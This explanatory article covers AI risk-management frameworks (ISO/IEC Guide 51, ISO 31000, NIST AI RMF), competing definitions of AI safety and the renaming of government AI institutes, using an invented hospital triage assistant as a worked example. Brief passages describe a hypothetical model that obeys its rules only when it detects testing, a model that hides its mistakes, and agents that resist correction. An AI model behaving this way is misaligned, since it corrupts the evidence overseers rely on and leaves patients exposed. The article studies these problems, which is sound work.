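# Frameworks for managing the risks of deployed AI models, and what "AI safety" means in governance and in research

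## What risk management of a deployed AI model involves

Risk management of a deployed AI model means finding out how the model could harm people once they rely on it, and reducing the chance and size of that harm to a level that somebody has agreed to accept. Deployment means putting a model, or a product built on one, to real use, though frameworks differ on whether use inside the company that built the model counts. Organisations manage these risks under voluntary guidance, standards that an auditor can certify them against, laws and, for the largest AI companies, their own policies. Most of these frameworks use terms and a procedure that standards bodies had settled before the current generation of AI models existed.

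### Harm, hazard, risk and tolerance

*Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, gives the plainest definitions of the terms used in risk management. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote it for people drafting safety standards for any kind of product. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and what chance anyone has of avoiding or limiting the damage.

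For example, suppose an emergency department uses triage software, which ranks arriving patients by urgency based on what a nurse records about them. The hazard is that the software ranks a patient too low. The harm is what a patient in respiratory failure suffers after being left in the waiting room for two hours as a result. The size of the risk depends on how many critically ill patients arrive, how often the software ranks them too low, and whether a nurse notices in time.

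No set of precautions eliminates that risk. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, uses "risk tolerance" for the level of risk that a person or organisation is willing to take on. ISO/IEC prefer "tolerable risk" and tie it to the current values of society. The two levels can differ, since a hospital board might accept more missed patients than the town it serves would. A risk tolerance written down as a rule is an acceptance criterion. According to the report, AI companies often leave their tolerance implicit in their policies and practices, and no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

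ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A product can meet that definition and still occasionally injure people, so ISO/IEC warn drafters that the public tends to take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. AI researchers often use the word in yet another sense.

Managers outside product safety tend to start from a broader definition of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. By this definition, an overspent budget is one of the hospital's risks, and harm to a patient counts because patients' health is among the hospital's objectives. A company with narrower objectives could in principle follow the same guideline and count fewer things as risks. A third edition of the guideline is at the committee-draft stage.

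### The model, the system and the use

An AI model is the trained network by itself. An AI system is a model together with the software, instructions, safeguards and screens through which people use it. In the hospital's case, a model developer trained a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. A software firm then built the system by writing instructions for ranking patients, connecting the model to the hospital's records and showing the result on a screen as an ordered list. The use is what a particular nurse does with that list at the desk while thirty people wait.

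*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a mid-2025 survey of nurses in nine emergency departments in Shanghai who were working with an AI triage system. The system took vital signs from the hospital's records, analysed the patient's complaint and recommended one of four levels of urgency.

The distinction matters because risk can change at one of these levels without showing up in tests at another. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as the other models on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models. A software firm that retrained a model to sound kinder to patients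 could introduce the same errors and not detect them from the benchmark scores.

### The cycle, worked on an invented hospital

ISO 31000 sets out the steps in order: set the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against the criteria, treat those that are too large, then monitor and review, keeping records. Guide 51 gives designers a similar procedure, which they repeat until the risk from each hazard is tolerable. Bengio and colleagues group the steps under four headings: identification; analysis and evaluation; mitigation; and governance, which determines who in the organisation is responsible for the other three. These frameworks differ more in their labels than in the procedure they describe. All the hospital's figures below are invented.

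Identifying hazards starts with who will use the assistant and how. ISO/IEC want designers to consider both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. One example is a nurse who stops double-checking a tool that is nearly always right. The software firm must therefore list over-trust as a hazard, even if it instructs nurses in the manual to check every ranking.

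Analysis puts numbers on the hazard. The hospital has 40,000 arrivals a year, of whom 2%, or 800, are critical. The assistant ranks 5% of those 800 too low, which makes 40. Nurses look at each ranking and catch 90% of the errors, leaving 4:

40,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 4

These four patients are in danger. A full analysis would also need to estimate how many of them come to harm, and how badly.

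Evaluation compares the result with the tolerance. If the hospital has written down that it will accept at most five such patients a year, the assistant passes with four. One way to test whether five was the right limit is to look at how the nurses did unaided. Four is a large improvement if they used to rank 20 critical patients a year too low, but if they used to miss two, the hospital has doubled the danger while meeting its own criterion. Some AI companies use a related idea called "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

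ISO/IEC set an order of preference for treating risks. Designers should first remove or reduce the hazard by changing the design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail or be bypassed and users do not always follow instructions. The invented hospital relies almost entirely on a guard, the nurse's check. A design change would be a software rule that keeps every patient with dangerously low blood oxygen in the top rank, whatever the model's output. Risk treatments also have side effects. The firm could make the assistant rank every doubtful patient high, but 39,200 of the arrivals are not critical, and if the assistant moved even 5% of them to the top, 1,960 non-critical patients would compete for attention with the 800 critical ones.

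The next step is monitoring. Over some months, the hurried nurses come to trust the assistant, and their catch rate falls from 90% to 60%.

| Per year | Nurses catch 90% | Nurses catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 800 | 800 |
| Ranked too low by the assistant | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that nurses correct | 36 | 24 |
| Patients left ranked too low | 4 | 16 |

The residual risk has quadrupled, even though the model and the software have not changed, because nurses now miss 40% of errors, up from 10%. To get back to four patients by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the model's error rate from 5% to 1.25%. The risk is now well above the hospital's tolerance, so the hospital has to repeat the cycle.

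### Where such numbers come from

The 5% depends partly on the test as well as on the model. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool written cases and had it choose among four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. But those 64 responses came from four case descriptions covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the tool made no such error. A hospital's real error rate would therefore depend heavily on which emergencies came in.

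The measured error rate would also depend on the form of the answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same four descriptions. With the original wording, which required a single letter as the answer, the models ranked the emergencies too low 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might phrase them and let the models reply in prose, the error rate was 50%. With the rewritten cases and a forced letter, it was 21%. All the errors in the prose replies were advice to be seen the same day, which counted as one level below "emergency department now", so some of the gap probably comes from converting prose into a grade.

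Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the models they tested date from early 2026, so these percentages are not a useful guide to a current product. The finding that format affects the results is still relevant. In the invented hospital, the software firm chooses the format when it designs the screen. The 5% therefore describes the whole system, and the developer's own tests of the model alone could give quite a different figure.

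The nurses' 90% is even less certain because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers 19.8%, down from 79.7%. Both rates for wrong suggestions, if treated as catch rates, are below the invented hospital's 60%. The comparison is loose because the product was simulated and was wrong far more often than one time in twenty, and the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

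Training people to use AI critically may not be enough to stop them from accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Time pressure probably makes people more likely to miss errors. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The drop from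 90% to 60% is hypothetical, but this evidence does not make it implausible.

### What the developer, the software firm and the hospital can see

None of the three organisations behind the assistant has all the numbers needed for the calculation. The model developer knows what data went into training, what problems arose and how the model did on internal tests, but it keeps much of this to itself. It does not observe the hospital's patients or nurses. The software firm knows its own instructions and test results and, if the contract allows, has a log of every ranking and correction. It cannot inspect the training and does not normally learn what happened to a patient. The hospital can observe its patients and staff and eventually learns the outcomes, but it has little way to tell why the model ranks as it does or to notice that an update from the developer has changed the rankings. Bengio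 and colleagues say that limited information sharing along this chain is a reason it is hard to tell which risks matter most, and that the spread of responsibility along it creates difficulties for liability law. Frameworks divide the duties among the three organisations in different ways.

The correction log can itself be misleading. When the nurses' catch rate falls, the corrections in the log drop from 36 a year to 24. To the software firm, which sees corrections but not outcomes, it looks as if the assistant's errors have fallen by a third. The hospital could find the 16 missed patients by following up people whom the assistant ranked low, but this would take time, because if the misses occur at random through the year, about 60% of months would turn up one or none. It would learn more quickly by measuring the catch rate itself. Some researchers have suggested "reliance drills" to check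 whether staff depend too much on an AI system. A hospital could run one by giving its nurses practice cases with rankings it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct.

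## What researchers and governance bodies mean by AI safety

AI safety has no agreed definition. Some researchers use the term to mean preventing accidents, others to mean preventing a catastrophe from AI systems more capable than people, and others to mean reducing any harm that AI does. The choice of definition influences which research attracts funding and whom governments consult. It also determines whether a problem such as the hospital's under-ranked patients counts as an AI safety problem.

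### The main definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, set much of the field's early technical agenda. It dealt with accidents, which it described as "unintended and harmful behavior" resulting from bad design. The problems it listed included how to avoid harmful side effects and how to let a system try new actions without doing damage. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, point out that the paper treated defence against attackers as a closely related but separate field.

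Other researchers define the field by the size of the harm. They worry that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and pursue goals that conflict with ours. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) describe "the AI safety problem" as the possibility that such systems threaten human survival or permanently disempower us. The central technical problem for these researchers is therefore alignment, which means making a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers or users intend. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a researcher's post, also focuses on technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, but it defines AI safety in the broad sense as "making sure that nothing bad happens" from training or deploying a model.

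Safety engineers start from a definition close to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" makes safety a property of the whole system in its setting, including the people who work with it and pressures such as staff shortages. Habli wants the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust, to help decide whether it is acceptable. Habli also takes a broader view of harm than Guide 51, keeping physical and psychological injury central but arguing that discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions need attention too.

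The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the widest definition. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The kind of harm, its size and the method of research make no difference, so the definition includes both a study of racial bias in hiring software and a philosophical argument about whether intelligent machines would seek power. It excludes some ethical work on AI whose main aim is not to reduce harm, such as research on who may legitimately hold power through AI or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed.

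### The concept researchers profess and the one they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but often do not follow it. The philosophers distinguish a manifest concept, the one people take themselves to be using, from an operative concept, the one that determines how they use a word. Their evidence is how researchers and organisations describe the field. For instance, Wikipedia's entry defined AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) defined their subject as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose these quotations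 to illustrate a tendency, so the examples do not show how common it is.

This evidence points to two rival concepts of AI safety. On the catastrophic conception, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On the engineering conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, and a project counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as hazard identification and risk analysis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best. They say a good concept should explain what unites the research that everyone already recognises as AI safety, and should help to reduce harm.

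The catastrophic conception is too narrow to explain the field. Most technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and techniques such as training on human preferences apply to harms of every size. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. The engineering conception would exclude theoretical work, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people. A definition broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to see what would unite them.

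To compare how different definitions of AI safety affect harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. The second considers only projects that address catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The two restricted communities will pass over some projects that would have prevented harm, and governments that consult them will miss some useful experts. Defining safety as the prevention of catastrophic harm from future systems can also lead to gatekeeping. Of two papers reporting similar experiments on current models, only the one that made a case about future systems would count as safety research. Under the same definition, a company could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation of the products it sells now.

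One worry is that catastrophic risk would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If preventing catastrophes does the most good, a community that ranks projects on merit will still put it first, though they suspect it will not rank first.

That reply assumes that the community can rank projects accurately. A community with perfect judgement and no restrictions cannot do worse than a restricted one, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conclusion follows almost automatically from how they set up the comparison. Real funders have to estimate a project's value, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out how many it would prevent, whereas a study of bias can report a measured improvement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A funder who prefers results it can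 check might therefore neglect catastrophic risk even where the expected harm is larger, and reserving some money for it could be a sensible correction. How research communities behave under different definitions is an empirical question that their thought experiment does not settle.

### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, wants the field to use more names because he thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him distinguishing "having AIs not kill everyone" from making banks' AI systems lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, makes a milder version of the point when he says that people worried about deepfakes should talk about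 deepfakes.

Albergotti, a technology journalist, also draws a comparison with the US workplace safety regulator, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to retrain people who have lost their jobs or to cut carbon emissions as well. Bias is also a politically divisive subject, and Albergotti fears that grouping it with bioweapons will make work on bioweapon risks divisive too.

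The two sides also disagree about the term's history. Yudkowsky guesses that researchers on AI bias are broadening it to end efforts to prevent extinction, but he offers no evidence of this motive. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says that academics and companies' trust-and-safety teams always worked with a broad definition, and that the UK government tried to narrow it in 2023. According to Albergotti, a small group concerned with catastrophic risk was mostly alone in using the phrase "AI safety" for a decade, while people working on bias saw themselves as a separate field. Nelson and Albergotti may both be right, since she is describing the work people did rather than who used the phrase.

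A single field could contain several named specialities, which would probably satisfy Aguirre. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any label, and conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They therefore disagree with Yudkowsky about who should work together as well as about terminology.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "AI safety" has widened, without saying whether it should have. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of terms such as "bullying" and "trauma". Their baseline is safety science, which focuses on harm to human health, property and the environment. They argue that AI safety has crept horizontally to new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice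 (including biased loan decisions) and existential risk. It has also crept vertically to milder harms. Safety engineers used to count severe psychological injury such as trauma, and researchers now include the anxiety or low mood that a chatbot or social media feed may cause.

By this baseline, fair lending and human extinction are both new concerns. Calling extinction new seems doubtful, though, because killing everyone is harm to human health on the largest possible scale. Much of existential risk therefore looks like a more severe form of an old harm. Fearnley and Habli have a better case for calling existential risk new when they point out that it also covers the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value.

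They see benefits and costs in the expansion. A wider concept encourages organisations to look for more kinds of harm and pushes them to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But it also divides researchers and makes it less clear what a test of "safety" measures, which can let developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

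### What the research literature covers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, examined whether published research supports the view of AI safety as a field about existential risk. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. Following citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383, about one in seven of the original total.

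They then sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The largest group covers noise and outliers, meaning corrupted, mislabelled or unusual data that make a model unreliable. The second covers lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs, and the third covers misspecified systems, whose designers misunderstood the system's purpose. The fourth covers lack of control enforcement, which includes aims that do not match human preferences. Unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing conditions follow. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the papers that directly discuss existential risk, along with theoretical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction.

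The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed AI safety research extends well beyond existential risk. The ranking is less informative, because a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose findings applied to only one domain, so a study of triage software would probably not have qualified. They did not cover LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where some AI safety communities hold much of their discussion, and their search closed on 1 November 2023. The review therefore cannot show how work is distributed across the whole field today.

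### Safety and security

Researchers also disagree about whether safety includes intentional harm. Lin and colleagues propose using intent to distinguish safety from security. They define a safe system as one that avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" and a secure system as one that is "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the recipient can repeat the calculation to detect accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes. Similarly, a developer who tests a model on a wide range of ordinary cases learns little about what a determined attacker could make it do.

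Habli also treats malicious harm as a security event and unintended harm as a safety incident. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report instead included malicious use under safety. Chinese has a single word for safety and security. The two also overlap in practice. For example, an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

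Safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is typically upstream. It deals with what a model could do regardless of the application, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

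Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

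For example, suppose a model receives a million requests for persuasive emails, 1,000 of them from fraudsters, and can't tell from the wording which ones those are. To block 90% of the fraudsters' requests, it must refuse 90% of all requests, including 899,100 honest ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They say that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions someone would ask in the process are about general biology. This example depends on how much practical help a model can give with the hard steps, which may have changed since early 2024. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. A company that runs its own model can also monitor accounts, because hundreds of queries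 from one user are better evidence of intent than a single query.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. They also think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because this stops non-consensual ones without burdening other users too much. The same reasoning could justify refusing help with certain areas of biology if refusing prevented enough harm. The choice then depends on how the harm of refusing honest users compares with the harm of helping a malicious one, which is far greater for a weapon that could kill thousands than for a phishing email.

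In reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The strongest reason to work on the model is that some sources of danger are present wherever it is used. If a model can break into computer networks, every product built on it starts with that ability, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it without the original safeguards. The same applies to misaligned aims. A model that learned in training to hide its mistakes may do so in both a hospital and a bank, and neither can inspect the training. The developer can look for the problem once, for everyone who will use the model.

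A model's abilities and aims do not determine how much harm it causes. In the hypothetical hospital, the risk quadrupled because nurses caught fewer errors, even though the model stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models is useful. They want red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what they can make it do, to give early warning of new abilities. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to failures such as accidents and bias. Tests of a model alone can reveal a danger, but they cannot establish that the model is safe in a particular hospital.

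### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, a bank's loan model rejects creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, although nobody intended it. In the second, a general-purpose model gives useful advice to a man who wants to poison his brother. In the third, a model follows its developer's rules whenever it detects a test and breaks them in real use.

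| What counts as AI safety | Biased loan model | Help for a poisoner | Deceiving testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended harmful behaviour (Amodei and colleagues) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if harm could follow |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No, with one victim | Yes |
| Harm to health, property or environment (safety science) | No | Security | Yes, if such harm could follow |
| Unacceptable risk from use (Habli) | Yes | Security | Yes, if harm could follow |
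| Unintended harmful outcomes (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if harm could follow |
| Any work to reduce harm (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fearnley and Habli treat biased lending as an addition to the traditional concept of safety because a refused loan injures nobody and damages no property. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition includes efforts to reduce the bias, but not necessarily efforts to give rejected applicants an explanation or a way to challenge the decision, since these may have a different aim. A bank that took their definition as a full list of its duties could overlook the need for appeals.

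The poisoner intends a physical injury, the kind of harm safety engineers have always put first, but Habli's rule about malice makes the case a security matter. It fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions, because the injury is not an accident and a man who gets an answer by asking plainly has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. They would call it a security failure if he had tricked the model into bypassing its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on how he asks. A request that mentions the brother reveals his intention, while a general question about toxic doses could come from a worried parent or a crime novelist. One murder is too small to count under the catastrophic conception, but the same help for someone planning to poison a city's water would qualify.

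Deceiving a tester corrupts the evidence on which the rest of risk management depends, even though the deception does not in itself injure anyone. If the hospital's model had ranked patients carefully only during tests, the true error rate would have been higher than 5%, and every estimate calculated from the 5% figure would have been too low. Habli says that people can claim freedom from unacceptable risk only with a degree of confidence, so deception weakens the claim even before a patient comes to harm. Repeating the same tests would not help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that worries about deception are one reason researchers want to study a model's internal computations as well as its behaviour.

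### How governments changed the word

Governments, like researchers, have used "AI safety" inconsistently. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term whose loosely shared meaning lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. The UK and US governments have since removed the word "safety" from the names of their main AI testing bodies.

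The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study, and stated that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. His account is hard to reconcile with an earlier official description of the institute, quoted by Fearnley and Habli, which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties".

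The UK government uses "security" in the new name mainly to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI, whereas Lin and colleagues use the word to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The poisoner example fits the government's remit better than the biased bank example does. The remit could also cover the deceptive model, because Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

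The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The old institute's mandate, as Albergotti summarised it, had ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick was more openly hostile to regulation than Kyle. CIO Dive quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the old institute's taskforce on national-security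 risks kept expanding under CAISI and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's own risk framework uses "safe" in a narrow sense.

NIST also runs a research consortium that develops ways to measure and evaluate AI. It founded the group in 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the group's purpose was to identify techniques and metrics that promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice keeps most of that sentence but changes the quoted phrase to "the development and use of AI".

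The research programme has changed less than that sentence suggests. NIST's announcement emphasises measurement, innovation and adoption, but one of the consortium's six task groups deals with assessing AI risks and another with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and attacks on language models. NIST is restarting a third, on chemical and biological security, that began in the original consortium. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST said that much of the previous work would continue and that it expected activities to resume in earnest in August. It also set out the only wording that members may use to describe the consortium in public, which says that the consortium promotes "innovative and secure development and use of AI" but does not include the word "safe".

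## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in the United States

The US government's general guidance on AI risk is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law. NIST wrote this voluntary framework for organisations of any size, in any industry, that build, buy or use AI systems. It covers systems as different as loan models and chatbots, and is separate from the federal testing of frontier models.

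### The four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is accountable for AI risks. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it tests the system for those risks and tracks them, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. The functions contain 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result to achieve. The table lists three from each function and shows what the invented hospital might do to meet them.

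| Subcategory | Result to achieve | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | An inventory of AI systems | Lists every AI tool in use, including any that a single department bought |
| Govern 2.3 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Has a named director sign the approval of the triage assistant |
| Govern 6.2 | Contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems | Rehearses triage without the assistant |
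| Map 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | Writes down that it will accept at most five critical patients a year left ranked too low |
| Map 2.2 | Documented limits of the system's knowledge, and how people will oversee its output | Records that nobody has tested the assistant on infants, and that a nurse checks each ranking |
| Map 5.1 | The likelihood and size of each impact | Estimates that four critical patients a year will stay ranked too low |
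| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the most significant risks first, and a record of what nobody will measure | Starts with missed emergencies, and notes that it cannot measure patients' trust |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance shown in conditions similar to real use | Runs the assistant on its own past arrivals, with nurses working at normal speed |
| Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the system is safe, within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Compares four with five, and checks what happens when the records system goes down |
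| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether to proceed | Approves or rejects the assistant |
| Manage 2.4 | A way to switch the system off, and someone responsible for doing so | Lets the nurse in charge turn it off at any hour |
| Manage 4.3 | Communication about incidents and errors, including to those affected | Tells the software firm and the patient about a serious error |

NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then Map, but they may take the functions in any order and use only the subcategories that suit their needs and resources. By the end of Map, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Manage 2.1, it also considers alternatives that do not use AI. The hospital, for example, would compare the assistant with hiring another triage nurse.

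NIST leaves much of the difficult detail open. Measure 2.3, for instance, sets no minimum test size. If the hospital tries the assistant on 1,000 past arrivals, only about 20 of them will be critical. An assistant that ranks 5% of critical patients too low would have about a 36% chance of making no errors on those 20 (0.95 to the power of 20). The hospital could then report a perfect score for an assistant that would rank 40 critical patients a year too low. NIST wants organisations to report the uncertainty in their measurements, which would expose the problem, but it does not set a limit on acceptable uncertainty.

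### Safety as one of seven characteristics

NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability: the system does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safety
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them
- explainability and interpretability: people can understand how it reached an output and what the output means
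- privacy
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias

NIST takes its narrow definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC technical specification. A safe system, when used in the conditions specified for it, does not create a situation where "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". These are almost the same kinds of harm as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, but the definition requires only danger, so a critical patient left in the waiting room counts as endangered even if she recovers. Read literally, it would make the hospital's assistant unsafe, because the assistant endangers four patients a year. Measure 2.6 softens this by pairing the demonstration that a system is safe with a check of the remaining risk against the organisation's tolerance.

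The biased loan model from the previous section can count as safe even though it is unfair, but the bank would still have to evaluate it for bias to meet Measure 2.11. NIST avoids much of the dispute over whether bias belongs to AI safety by giving it a separate heading in the same framework. The safety label does affect priorities, because NIST reserves the most urgent treatment for safety risks that could cause serious injury or death.

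A model that helps someone poison another person endangers a life, so the problem falls under safety. It also falls under security and resilience, which NIST extends to misuse of a model. The framework has no separate heading for a model that behaves well only during tests. An organisation would probably deal with this under validity and reliability, since the test results don't indicate how the system performs in use.

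The characteristics can conflict. Removing details that could identify patients with rare conditions protects their privacy but may make the hospital's assistant less accurate for them. NIST says that organisations can measure such a trade-off, but that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that they should make it openly and be able to justify it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

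The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST tells organisations to follow any limits already set by law or their industry's rules, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist.

Two organisations can therefore follow the framework fully and reach opposite decisions. Suppose two hospitals test the same triage assistant, and each estimates that it would rank four critical patients a year too low. The first hospital, whose limit is five, starts using the assistant, while the second, whose limit is two, rejects it. Both have documented a risk tolerance, estimated the remaining risk and decided accordingly.

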